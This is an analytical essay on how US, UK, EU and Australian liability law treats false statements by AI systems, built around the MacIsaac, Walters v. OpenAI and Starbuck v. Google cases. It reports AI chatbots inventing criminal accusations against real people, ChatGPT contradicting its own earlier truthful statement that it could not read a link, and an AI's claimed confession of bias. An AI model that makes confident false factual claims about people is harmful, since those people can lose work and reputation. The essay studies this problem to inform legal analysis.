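# How US, UK, EU and Australian liability law shapes incentives for truthful AI systems

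## What courts must decide about a false answer from an AI system

Liability law determines who, if anyone, must pay or put matters right when an AI system states something untrue about a person or a business. Most of the relevant law is defamation law, which protects reputation. Data protection, consumer and negligence law cover some of what defamation leaves out. The United States, the European Union, England and Wales, and Australia mostly apply rules written for newspapers, search engines and websites, and those rules differ. Within the EU, each member state has its own defamation law, though data protection law and the rules for online hosts are common. The same mistake can therefore cost a company a good deal in one country and nothing in another, which may affect how hard the company works to prevent it.

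In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. The false claim came from an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its ordinary search results. The summary had mixed up his biography with that of another man with the same surname, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac sued in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He had said in The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) that Google had apologized, but he alleged in his lawsuit that it never had, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. A notice of discontinuance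 ended the suit on July 29 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), and no court ruled on any of these claims.

Canada is outside the four regimes, but the same facts would raise the same problem in any of them, beginning with whom to sue. Google is the obvious defendant as the developer, meaning the company that builds an AI model or offers its own AI service to the public. If a concert hall had used someone else's model to write artist biographies for its website, the hall would be a deployer, and MacIsaac might have had a claim against it as well. The members of the public who cited what they had read when they complained to the First Nation are also possible defendants. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) notes that in English law anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. The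 writers of the articles about the other Mr. MacIsaac are the least promising defendants, since they wrote about somebody else.

A clickbait website published a made-up quotation from Binns about whether an AI-generated Hagrid might replace the actor in future Harry Potter films, and it got his university wrong. The website would be liable if the words were defamatory, but its owners are hard to identify and may have no assets. An order against the site also would not stop the model from generating the same quotation for other users. For both reasons, Binns and Edwards regard the developer as the more attractive defendant.

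*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the terms of generative AI services, found that these contracts instead make the user solely responsible for outputs, although the company alone determines the underlying model. Such terms may settle responsibility between developer and user, but MacIsaac was not a party to any agreement between Google and the people who searched for his name.

### Where false output comes from

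False output, often called hallucination, is an untrue statement of fact from an AI system. A language model learns from a very large amount of text which sequences of words are likely, and uses those likelihoods to write. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one such model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

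Kalai and colleagues note that a model can learn the patterns of spelling, but a birthday is arbitrary, so skill with language does not help to work it out. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when its own probabilities are used to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors. The sorting goes badly for arbitrary facts, so the writing does too. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to give false answers on at least 20 percent of birthdays after this first stage of training. False answers are therefore a particular risk for people who seldom appear in the training text.

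Later training reduces errors, but the usual tests discourage developers from removing them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, so developers who tune models to do well on such tests reward guessing.

In MacIsaac's case, the articles about the other man were real, but the system attached them to the wrong person. *Libel by Chatbot* (Browning, 2026) recounts how ChatGPT accused Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment, citing a nonexistent *Washington Post* story about an Alaskan trip that never happened. Checking an answer against its sources might catch either error, though in MacIsaac's case the check would also need to confirm that the source was about the right man.

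Developers probably cannot eliminate false output. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible input correctly, and concludes from it that the practical aim is to manage and disclose errors.

Users may also see different errors. A model draws its words from probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers, as with the three birthdays. Small changes in the query can also change a search summary. A few days after MacIsaac went public, a search for his name alone returned no AI biography, but a search for his name plus a town connected to the other man still produced the statement that MacIsaac had been "convicted of sexual assault". Google's spokesperson described AI Overviews as "dynamic and frequently changing". In a pending American case, James Keene, who describes himself as a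 former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews at various times described him as serving a life sentence for multiple convictions, as serving one for the murders of three women, and as serving one in Butner, North Carolina. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out the allegations, which remain unproven. This variation is a problem for claimants because there is no fixed text to put before the court, and usually only the developer can know how many people saw each version.

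### Publisher or intermediary

Courts in all four jurisdictions must answer roughly the same questions. They must decide whether the developer is a publisher or an intermediary, whether the claimant must prove fault, how much harm is enough, what difference a warning to users or a complaint makes, and what the court can order.

In defamation law, a publisher is anyone legally responsible for communicating a statement to a third person. An intermediary, such as a host or search engine, carries, stores or points to content that others made. Many legal systems give intermediaries some protection from liability for that content, though sometimes only until they learn of the problem.

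Libel law distinguished publishers from distributors before the internet existed. In the US, a newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had published it first, while a library or newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel (Brannon and Holmes, 2024, *Section 230*). In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe like a newsstand. Four years later a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy used screening software and volunteers to remove offensive messages. A service that tried to clean up its message boards therefore took on more liability than one that left them alone. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. EU law offers narrower protection, covering hosts that promptly remove unlawful content once they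 learn of it.

Generated text fits neither category well. The argument against treating the developer as an intermediary is that nobody else wrote the sentence. The user supplies a prompt, which is hardly the same as the information in the answer. Keene alleges that the AI Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had received a life sentence, and that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. A person libeled on a message board can, at least in theory, sue whoever posted the message, but the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* points out that generated text has no such human author. Binns and Edwards report a scholarly consensus that model providers should not receive the protections of platforms.

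A chatbot developer is not quite like a newspaper, whose editors can read an article before printing it, because the developer has usually not seen an answer before the user does. Withdrawing an answer also differs from taking a book off a library shelf, because the model can still generate another like it. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* concludes that AI search tools are neither simply distributors nor full authors. The law firm Benesch raises the possibility that the user who typed the query is the publisher, or that no one is.

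Courts must decide how much it matters that a false answer was produced automatically. In 2009 an English judge held that Google did not publish the snippets in its search results, largely because no human reviewed them. An Australian court rejected that approach because search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them". Binns and Edwards think the English decision is now a questionable guide even for search engines. The Australian reasoning seems stronger, since a company that designs and sells an automatic process has chosen what the process does. A more radical defense is that a language model's output means nothing until a reader gives it meaning, and so cannot defame anyone. But technology companies have persuaded some American courts to protect automated results as speech, and it is hard to see why the same output should be treated as meaningless when it injures someone.

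The legal vocabulary is still changing. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English legal experts, dropped the contrast between primary and secondary publishers from its 2026 statement on AI harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final text focuses on whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication.

### Fault, harm, notice and remedies

Fault is the state of mind or lack of care that a claimant must prove. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. Negligence requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The most demanding standard is actual malice, the American standard for public figures, which requires proof that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

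A model has no state of mind in the legal sense, so courts must look instead to the people who made and ran it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing defamation law can cope, because courts have long held people responsible for errors in the design or operation of machines without requiring that anyone intended the words. The liability standard that courts choose affects developers' incentives. Under strict liability, care benefits a developer only by reducing errors, while under negligence it is also a defense. A standard based on what the developer knew could reward it for not investigating, at least until someone complains.

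Harm was easy to see in MacIsaac's case because a concert was cancelled. Often, though, only one person reads the false answer, doubts it and tells nobody. Defamation law in England and Wales and most of Australia requires serious harm to reputation. Tedone (2026) observes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that this may be hard to prove when few users saw the statement and those users knew it might be inaccurate.

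Developers often warn users that answers may be wrong. Such a warning is different from notice, which is a complaint telling the developer about a specific false output. A warning may persuade a court that a sensible reader would not have taken the answer as fact, or that the developer took some care. It does little for the person named in the answer, who may never see it. It can also weaken the developer's defence, since a developer that prints a warning can hardly deny knowing that errors occur. MacIsaac's suit alleged such knowledge. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers in Bloomberg Government, considers disclaimers alone insufficient.

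Notice is more powerful, because the developer then knows about the false statement. The same lawyers expect courts to view a failure to act after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. But it is unclear what would count as acting. A newspaper can correct an article, whereas a developer that blocks one sentence may find that its system repeats the accusation in other words. Keene alleges that false statements about him continued long after he complained.

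The same difficulty affects remedies. Damages compensate for past injury, and MacIsaac sought $500,000 each in general, aggravated and punitive damages. An injunction is a court order to stop making or spreading a statement, and how useful it is depends on whether it covers one wording or every version of the accusation. Data protection law adds rights to have personal information corrected or erased. Binns and Edwards think these rights may protect people more meaningfully than libel law, which focuses on damages, but they consider whether compliance is technically feasible an open research question.

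### Refusal, grounding and regulatory arbitrage

A developer facing these risks can do several things besides pay claims. It can have its system refuse to answer a question or a class of questions, such as those about the criminal record of any named person. It can ground answers by tying them to retrieved sources and checking that the sources support them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every generated statement about a person be traceable to a source or marked as unsupported. The developer can also engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging products, contracts or corporate presence so that a more lenient law applies.

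Suppose a correct answer is worth *b* to the developer, a false one costs *c* in expected liability, and the answer is correct with probability *p*. Answering is profitable only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* must be greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If a false answer costs nine times what a correct one earns, the developer should want the system to answer only when it is more than 90 percent confident. Refusal withholds the answers below that threshold, regulatory arbitrage lowers *c*, and grounding is meant to raise *p*, so only grounding makes the answers themselves more reliable.

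A system that avoids lawsuits need not be truthful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model would give almost no grounds for a defamation suit, but it would be useless. A truthful system answers correctly when it has good grounds and admits uncertainty when it does not. There is some evidence that this is achievable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

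Defamation law also covers only some falsehoods. If the AI Overview had credited MacIsaac with a prize he never won, the statement would have been just as false, but he would have had little reason to sue. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes sponsored answers that steer the reader toward a product without stating anything false. A cautious developer might also suppress an accurate report of a real conviction, because it can still bring an expensive complaint. When the AI biography disappeared from searches for MacIsaac's name, any accurate account of his music in it disappeared too. The summary later returned, with a line saying that he had "made headlines for taking legal action against Google".

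## Walters v. OpenAI: warnings and proof of fault in Georgia

On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters. *Defamation in the AI Age*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the ruling as the first known American decision on defamation by AI with thorough reasoning. Judge Cason granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. She gave three independent grounds, and OpenAI's warnings about errors helped it on two.

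### The invented complaint

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated programs and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT for a summary of the complaint. Riehl was unusually hard to mislead on this subject because he sat on the foundation's board, had been friends with Walters for more than a decade, and already had the complaint itself and a press release about the suit.

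OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs. It is one party's account, but a law firm's summary of the order, Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), describes the same main steps. Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new session and gave it only a web link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents, which was true of the version he was using.

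Riehl entered the link again with no other text. This time ChatGPT produced a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. When he asked again whether it could read the link, the answer was yes and named Mark Walters as the embezzler. Walters had never held either post.

When Riehl prompted it further, ChatGPT gave more detail, including the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, supposedly a suit by the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), the complaint accused Walters of spending the foundation's money on himself and manipulating bank statements to hide it. No such case existed. Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number ChatGPT had supplied belonged to an unrelated lawsuit.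 He then called Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. All this took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never published the accusation. The next day, he and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word, but neither could reproduce the error.

Riehl had seen several warnings. The terms of use he had accepted cautioned that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". A line below the text box, visible throughout the exchange, read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". When he asked about news coverage of the case, ChatGPT's reply gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, long before the real complaint was filed. He also knew from months of use that it sometimes produced "flat-out fictional" answers.

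Walters sued in June 2023 without first contacting OpenAI. OpenAI asked the Gwinnett County Superior Court to dismiss the case at the start, but the court's January 2024 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let it continue and gave no reasons. Both sides then gathered documents and took testimony, so Judge Cason had a full record when she ruled.

### What an American claimant must prove

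State law governs defamation in the United States, but the Supreme Court has restricted it under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A claimant in Georgia must prove four things: a false and defamatory statement about the claimant, communication of it to a third person without a legal privilege, fault amounting to at least negligence, and harm. Some accusations, such as those of a crime or of dishonesty in one's profession, are defamation per se, which means the law traditionally presumes harm. An accusation of embezzlement is a clear example.

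The constitutional limits mostly concern fault. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials suing for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to public figures. Claimants must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one. Recklessness requires more than carelessness, because the defendant must have been aware that the statement was probably false. When the defendant is an organization, the people responsible for the publication must have had that awareness.

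*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set the rules for defamation claims by private people. The Court reasoned that private people, unlike public figures, usually cannot reach the media to answer a falsehood. States may therefore let them win without proving actual malice, but may not impose liability without fault. *Gertz* also requires actual malice for presumed or punitive damages. In 1985 the Court relaxed that rule for statements on matters of purely private concern, in a case about a report sent to five subscribers.

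A person can be a public figure for every purpose or only in connection with a controversy they have joined. OpenAI argued that Walters qualified on both grounds. It defined the controversy as the advocacy work of gun rights organizations, which he discussed on air to a large audience. Walters replied that the statement was about embezzlement at the foundation, which nobody had been debating until ChatGPT made it up. He argued that a defendant cannot create a controversy and then use it as a defense.

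Judge Cason held that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure. His objection to OpenAI's broad definition has some force, because under it an activist would have to prove actual malice over almost any invented crime set within their own movement. But his status did not decide the case, because she found no negligence either.

### The three grounds for judgment

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Judge Cason wrote that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew ChatGPT had made things up before and had received repeated warnings, "would not have believed the output was stating 'actual facts'" about Walters without trying to verify it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. OpenAI's expert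 had testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags", the ABA Journal reported. The standard also allows the reader "time for reflection", according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, so the reader's first impression is not decisive. Judge Cason also found that Riehl himself had not believed the accusation.

The evidence about Riehl's belief was more mixed than that finding suggests. He testified that he knew at once that ChatGPT had described the wrong lawsuit. But he also called the accusation "very convincing" and said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that he had at one point suspected that ChatGPT was describing a different lawsuit against Walters, found in non-public files. According to Walters' brief, Riehl did not know the accusation was false until he spoke to Gottlieb.

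A judge deciding a motion for summary judgment must view the facts in the light most favorable to the party opposing it, here Walters. Riehl's disbelief seems open to dispute on that testimony. The wording about verification has a similar weakness, because a reader who searches for news reports and telephones the supposed victim has treated the accusation as a factual claim that might be true.

The ruling on fault is better supported. Georgia courts judge negligence in defamation by what a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would have done, given the skill and experience normal in its profession. Claimants usually establish this through an expert. Walters produced no expert, testimony or documents on the point. He asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not contested negligence, although OpenAI had contested it in a section of its brief.

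OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that all major language models produce such errors and that no company had eliminated them. He described how OpenAI trained its models on enormous amounts of data, then refined them with human feedback. He also thought it technically infeasible for a developer to check answers for accuracy as the system generates them. Nobody rebutted this evidence. Judge Cason accepted that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce mistakes and counted its warnings as further evidence of care.

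Walters' main argument was that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make things up. Judge Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for any error "no matter the care it took". This seems right, since newspapers know that their reporters sometimes get things wrong, and they are not negligent merely for printing the next edition. A narrower claim, that OpenAI had left out some affordable safeguard, would have avoided this problem, but Walters offered no evidence for such a claim.

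To show actual malice, Walters relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT invents things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". But actual malice must be shown for the particular statement, and there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about this one before the lawsuit. Judge Cason also held that OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors ruled out recklessness.

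Walters objected that this reasoning would let a company release a machine that defames people and escape liability because no employee reads the output. That is a fair description until someone complains. In *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh tentatively argues that a developer could be found to have acted with actual malice if it received notice of a specific false output and refused to act. Developers would then need a system for blocking statements after a complaint. A Delaware judge has since allowed a claim against Google, based partly on notice, to proceed.

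Walters' claim for damages was the weakest part of his case. He admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking actual damages. In text messages, he celebrated the "massive publicity" the lawsuit had brought him. He asked instead for presumed damages, but Judge Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption. She also treated the statement as a matter of public concern, which meant presumed damages required actual malice.

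Walters' claim for punitive damages also failed, because he had not shown actual malice and had not first asked for a correction or retraction, as Georgia requires. He argued that a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and it was unclear how OpenAI could retract a remark made in one private chat. A request could still have given OpenAI a reason to prevent the accusation from appearing again. Walters complained in his brief that OpenAI would not say whether it had taken steps to do so.

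### Whether a warning binds the person defamed

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much, and that Walters should have dropped it once he admitted he had suffered no damage. He also observes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, bringing this kind of lawsuit is pointless. The argument over warnings is therefore the most important one in the case.

Before the ruling, Volokh had argued in *Large Libel Models*, an excerpt from his article published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that warnings are not enough to avoid liability. Users who accept the terms of use may give up their own right to sue, but not the rights of the person named in the answer. A newspaper cannot call someone a child molester and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate, let alone by printing a general warning on its front page. People who repeat a rumor can be liable even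 if they identify it as a rumor and say they do not believe it. Labeling a text as fiction may work, because the text then makes no factual claim. But AI developers advertise their chatbots as generally reliable, with some risk of error, rather than as fiction writers.

OpenAI had cited decisions in which cautious wording defeated a claim. Walters pointed out that most of them concerned opinions or predictions, such as a remark that an audit "should prove" fraud. ChatGPT's answer about him was an unhedged statement of fact on a page that carried a general warning. He also relied on a Georgia decision under which even the label "novel" does not protect a statement that readers could reasonably take as fact about a real person.

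Judge Cason's ruling can partly avoid these objections because she did not rely on general warnings alone. AEI, an American think tank, quotes her observation that ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation filed its complaint. Such a warning is much more informative than a general statement that errors happen, because it gives the reader a specific reason to distrust the answer. But ChatGPT's later replies contradicted the warning, and Riehl testified that they led him to disbelieve the statement about internet access.

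A general warning matters only as evidence of what the reader understood, and does not bind the person defamed as a contract would. Its effect should therefore depend on the reader. If Riehl had been an employer checking a job applicant, with no copy of the complaint and no friend at the foundation to call, he might have believed the accusation and rejected the applicant. A court could still say that a sensible employer would have checked, but by then the applicant would have lost the job. Haynes Boone notes that the ruling leaves open what happens when a recipient believes the output, when many people see it, when the claimant has notified the developer, or when the claimant can prove a loss. Adams (2026) points out in the Delaware decision *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the state's law does not require proof that anyone believed the statement.

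Later claims are less like Riehl's exchange. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts the two lawsuits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI output saying that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register a securities offering, and he settled the rest without admitting wrongdoing. An answer that is mostly right and summarizes real documents has few of the warning signs that Riehl saw. Grybniak also alleges that the false statements continued after he told both companies about them.

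Tedone leaves open whether courts will keep giving warnings the same weight when AI systems become more accurate and more trusted, and asks whether an English court that reached the same result would do so for the same reasons. Riehl's experience of fictional answers helped OpenAI because it made his belief in this one less reasonable. A developer whose system is nearly always right would have a harder time arguing that nobody should have believed it. Under this part of the ruling, accuracy therefore gives a developer no legal advantage and may even be a disadvantage, though this is unlikely to make any company prefer an unreliable product, since customers would leave.

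### Industry practice as a measure of care

The negligence standard at least concerns what the developer did to prevent errors. Goldman objects that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the industry standard for itself and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies without its resources may not. He also expects expensive disputes over what the industry is, what its standards are, and whether a defendant should have adopted a newer, more effective method.

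Goldman may overstate OpenAI's advantage. A large company is not necessarily the most careful one, and a claimant's expert could compare OpenAI with a competitor that checked its answers against sources more thoroughly. The finding that OpenAI led the industry rested on evidence that Walters did not rebut, so it does not bind later courts. Goldman also seems to read the order too broadly in taking it to imply that steps against hallucination categorically rule out actual malice. In the Delaware decision, Judge Adams noted that the Georgia result also depended on the absence of other evidence of malice. A developer's general work on accuracy would not explain why it ignored a complaint about a specific accusation.

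The deeper problem is that industry practice is a relative measure. Suppose every developer's system gives a false answer to one in ten questions about people. A company that matches the others already meets the standard, so halving its errors would gain it little extra protection. The standard does put pressure on a company that falls behind, and one developer's improvement can eventually raise what courts expect of the rest. It does much less about bad habits that all developers share, such as testing models in ways that reward a guess over "I don't know", a practice that Kalai and colleagues criticized.

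Some of the care OpenAI received credit for was also ordinary product development. Training on large amounts of text and refining the model with human feedback make a chatbot more useful in general. Neither step specifically protects people whose names come up in answers about crime.

In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh prefers an analogy with defective products. A claim of negligent design typically depends on whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. Walters had promising facts for such a claim. ChatGPT first correctly replied that it could not open the link, then produced a summary when Riehl entered the same link again. An expert could have examined whether a simple safeguard would have made ChatGPT repeat the correct reply. White's evidence that a developer cannot check every answer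 in real time does not rule this out, since the safeguard would only need to detect that the system had no document to summarize.

A design test would be stricter for developers than a comparison with competitors, because a whole industry can neglect a cheap precaution. It would also be harder to apply, because judges and juries would have to decide whether a proposed safeguard worked, how many good answers it would block, and whether it was available when the developer released the model. Goldman's worry about expensive factual disputes applies here too.

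### What the ruling rewards

After Walters, developers can reduce their risk of liability at almost no cost by warning users often, both in the terms of use and on the screen where they read the answers. Such warnings helped OpenAI show that a reader should have been skeptical, that it had taken care, and that it had not been reckless. But they do not make an answer any more likely to be true.

The ruling also gives developers a reason to invest in accuracy, provided they can prove that they did. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, attributes the win on negligence to OpenAI's leading efforts against hallucination and its warnings to users. A developer that wants the same result should keep records of its training and testing and have an expert ready to compare it with competitors. The lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government recommend keeping logs of prompts, outputs and moderation decisions,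 and having humans review sensitive topics such as crime. The incentive weakens once a company can show that it is doing as much as everyone else, and none of the three grounds for the ruling depended on how often ChatGPT was wrong.

For statements about public figures, the actual malice standard gives a developer even less reason to look for errors before someone complains, though Georgia's retraction rule encourages claimants to complain before they sue. Until someone complains, the expected liability for a false answer about someone like Walters is low, so a developer has little legal reason to make its system decline when it is unsure. ChatGPT's first response to the link was truthful, and the court counted it in OpenAI's favor even though the next response contradicted it.

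## Starbuck v. Google: notice, actual malice and Section 230

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, says he complained to Google for almost two years before he sued, whereas Mark Walters sued OpenAI without first telling it about the mistake. On July 24, 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's claim. She did not find Google liable. She also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. The case can now go on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. This may show what a developer does when told that its system is making false accusations.

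### The complaints and the 22 statements

Starbuck has not yet had to prove his account, which begins in December 2023. He says he found that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, falsely tied him to a notorious white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X, naming Google and its chief executive, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and the two corresponded by email. In February 2024 Google merged Bard with its newer system, Gemini, and Starbuck complained on X again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned the day before. He then sent written complaints dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

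Starbuck is suing only over statements made afterwards. His complaint lists 22 statements by Google's AI products between August 14 and October 17, 2025, 17 of them from a single fortnight in August. According to these statements, several women had accused him of sexual assault, he had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and he had shot a man in the leg with a handgun. Four of them placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Google does not contend that any of this is true. When Starbuck filed the $15 million suit, Google's spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, since every statement it lists dates from 2025.

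Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 people. He got the figure from the AI's responses, which also included a claim that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to disbelieve all of the AI's output except this.

Google is surely right about the evidence. Chatbots do not normally have access to data on how many people have read a given statement, and an unsupported precise number looks much like the invented birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Volokh, who thinks other parts of Starbuck's case could succeed, calls such admissions "red herrings" in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Actual malice concerns what Google knew, and a chatbot's remarks about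 its maker are not evidence of that.

### Why the motion to dismiss failed

A motion to dismiss tests what the claimant has alleged, before either side has produced evidence. The judge accepts the factual allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in the claimant's favor. Delaware lets the case continue if success is "reasonably conceivable", which Adams took to mean possible rather than probable. Federal courts apply a stricter test, requiring the claim to be plausible. The summary of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive.

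Google argued first that Starbuck had not alleged any damage. Delaware presumes harm from some kinds of accusation, but Tennessee does not, and Google wanted Tennessee law to apply. Adams did not need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described his fear that someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family.

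Google next argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He had described two people without naming them. One was a woman who asked him about assault accusations after a member of her mothers' group pulled up an AI biography of him. The other was a stranger who had read something on Google AI that led him to believe Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot. Starbuck also said that his children and colleagues had seen false statements.

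Adams held that such general descriptions were enough. The doubtful figure of 2.8 million users also helped Starbuck. If the AI had told that many people something false about him, she could infer that at least some of them had received the 22 listed statements. She declined to infer that the AI had never told the truth, because that inference would have favored Google.

Google relied on Walters to argue that readers who had seen its warnings could not reasonably have believed the answers. Adams pointed out that Judge Cason had ruled in that case after discovery, when she knew which warnings Riehl had seen and what he already knew about the subject. The Delaware court had no such record. Google asked Adams to take notice of its disclaimers, but she declined because she could not tell what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

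Google's last argument concerned actual malice, which Starbuck must prove because both sides accept for now that he is a public figure. Claimants can prove it through circumstantial evidence, such as a defendant's motive, a story too improbable for any careful person to repeat, or a refusal to correct a known error. Adams found that Starbuck had alleged enough. Starbuck relied on his complaints, the AI's tendency to invent sources, and its supposed confession of bias. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but would not rule it out without evidence, which illustrates how little a claimant has to show at this stage.

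The letters to the legal department are much stronger support. Google objected that Starbuck had not attached them, so nobody could tell which falsehoods they covered. Adams replied that Google had not attached them either, and that they might have described the same accusations that appeared in the 22 statements. Both letters predate all 22 statements, so at best they covered earlier versions. How closely the earlier and later accusations match may be the most important fact in the case.

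Delaware's leniency does not fully explain the result. In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of James Keene's suit over AI Overviews proceed, although Keene faced the stricter federal test and must also prove actual malice. Google had argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the answers as fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Bot Mutiny reported that Durkin treated the question of whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as disputed. Google's warnings have therefore not yet ended either case early, though they might have if courts had read Walters as a general rule.

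### What discovery has to settle

Starbuck will have to find people who read the system's answers about him. His lawyer told the court that the two people he described would probably have to give their names and testify, and accepted that this might be a problem. If Starbuck or his friends obtained most of the 22 answers while checking what the system would say, those answers misled nobody. Volokh also distinguishes people who might have been deceived from people investigating a known hallucination, as Riehl was for part of his session. Google's records could show how many other users received similar answers.

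The parties must also establish which warnings appeared on which of the several products in the case. Starbuck has to prove that the people responsible for the output knew or suspected that it was false. At a newspaper those people would usually be the reporter and the editor, but at Google they might be engineers, complaint handlers or lawyers. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers did not count as notice to the people in charge of the AI. Adams found no binding authority for that argument and left the question for later. The question is likely to matter in every case of this kind.

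### How a complaint can create actual malice

Volokh set out the theory behind Starbuck's best argument in a 2023 Volokh Conspiracy post, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A company designing a model almost certainly does not know that the model will accuse a particular person of a particular crime. Suppose that person then writes to the company, pointing out that the quotations the model attributes to a newspaper do not appear in it and that no court has any record of the prosecution the model describes. An employee can confirm this with a couple of searches. From then on, someone at the company knows the statement is false, and if the company keeps supplying it to users, it does so knowingly or recklessly.

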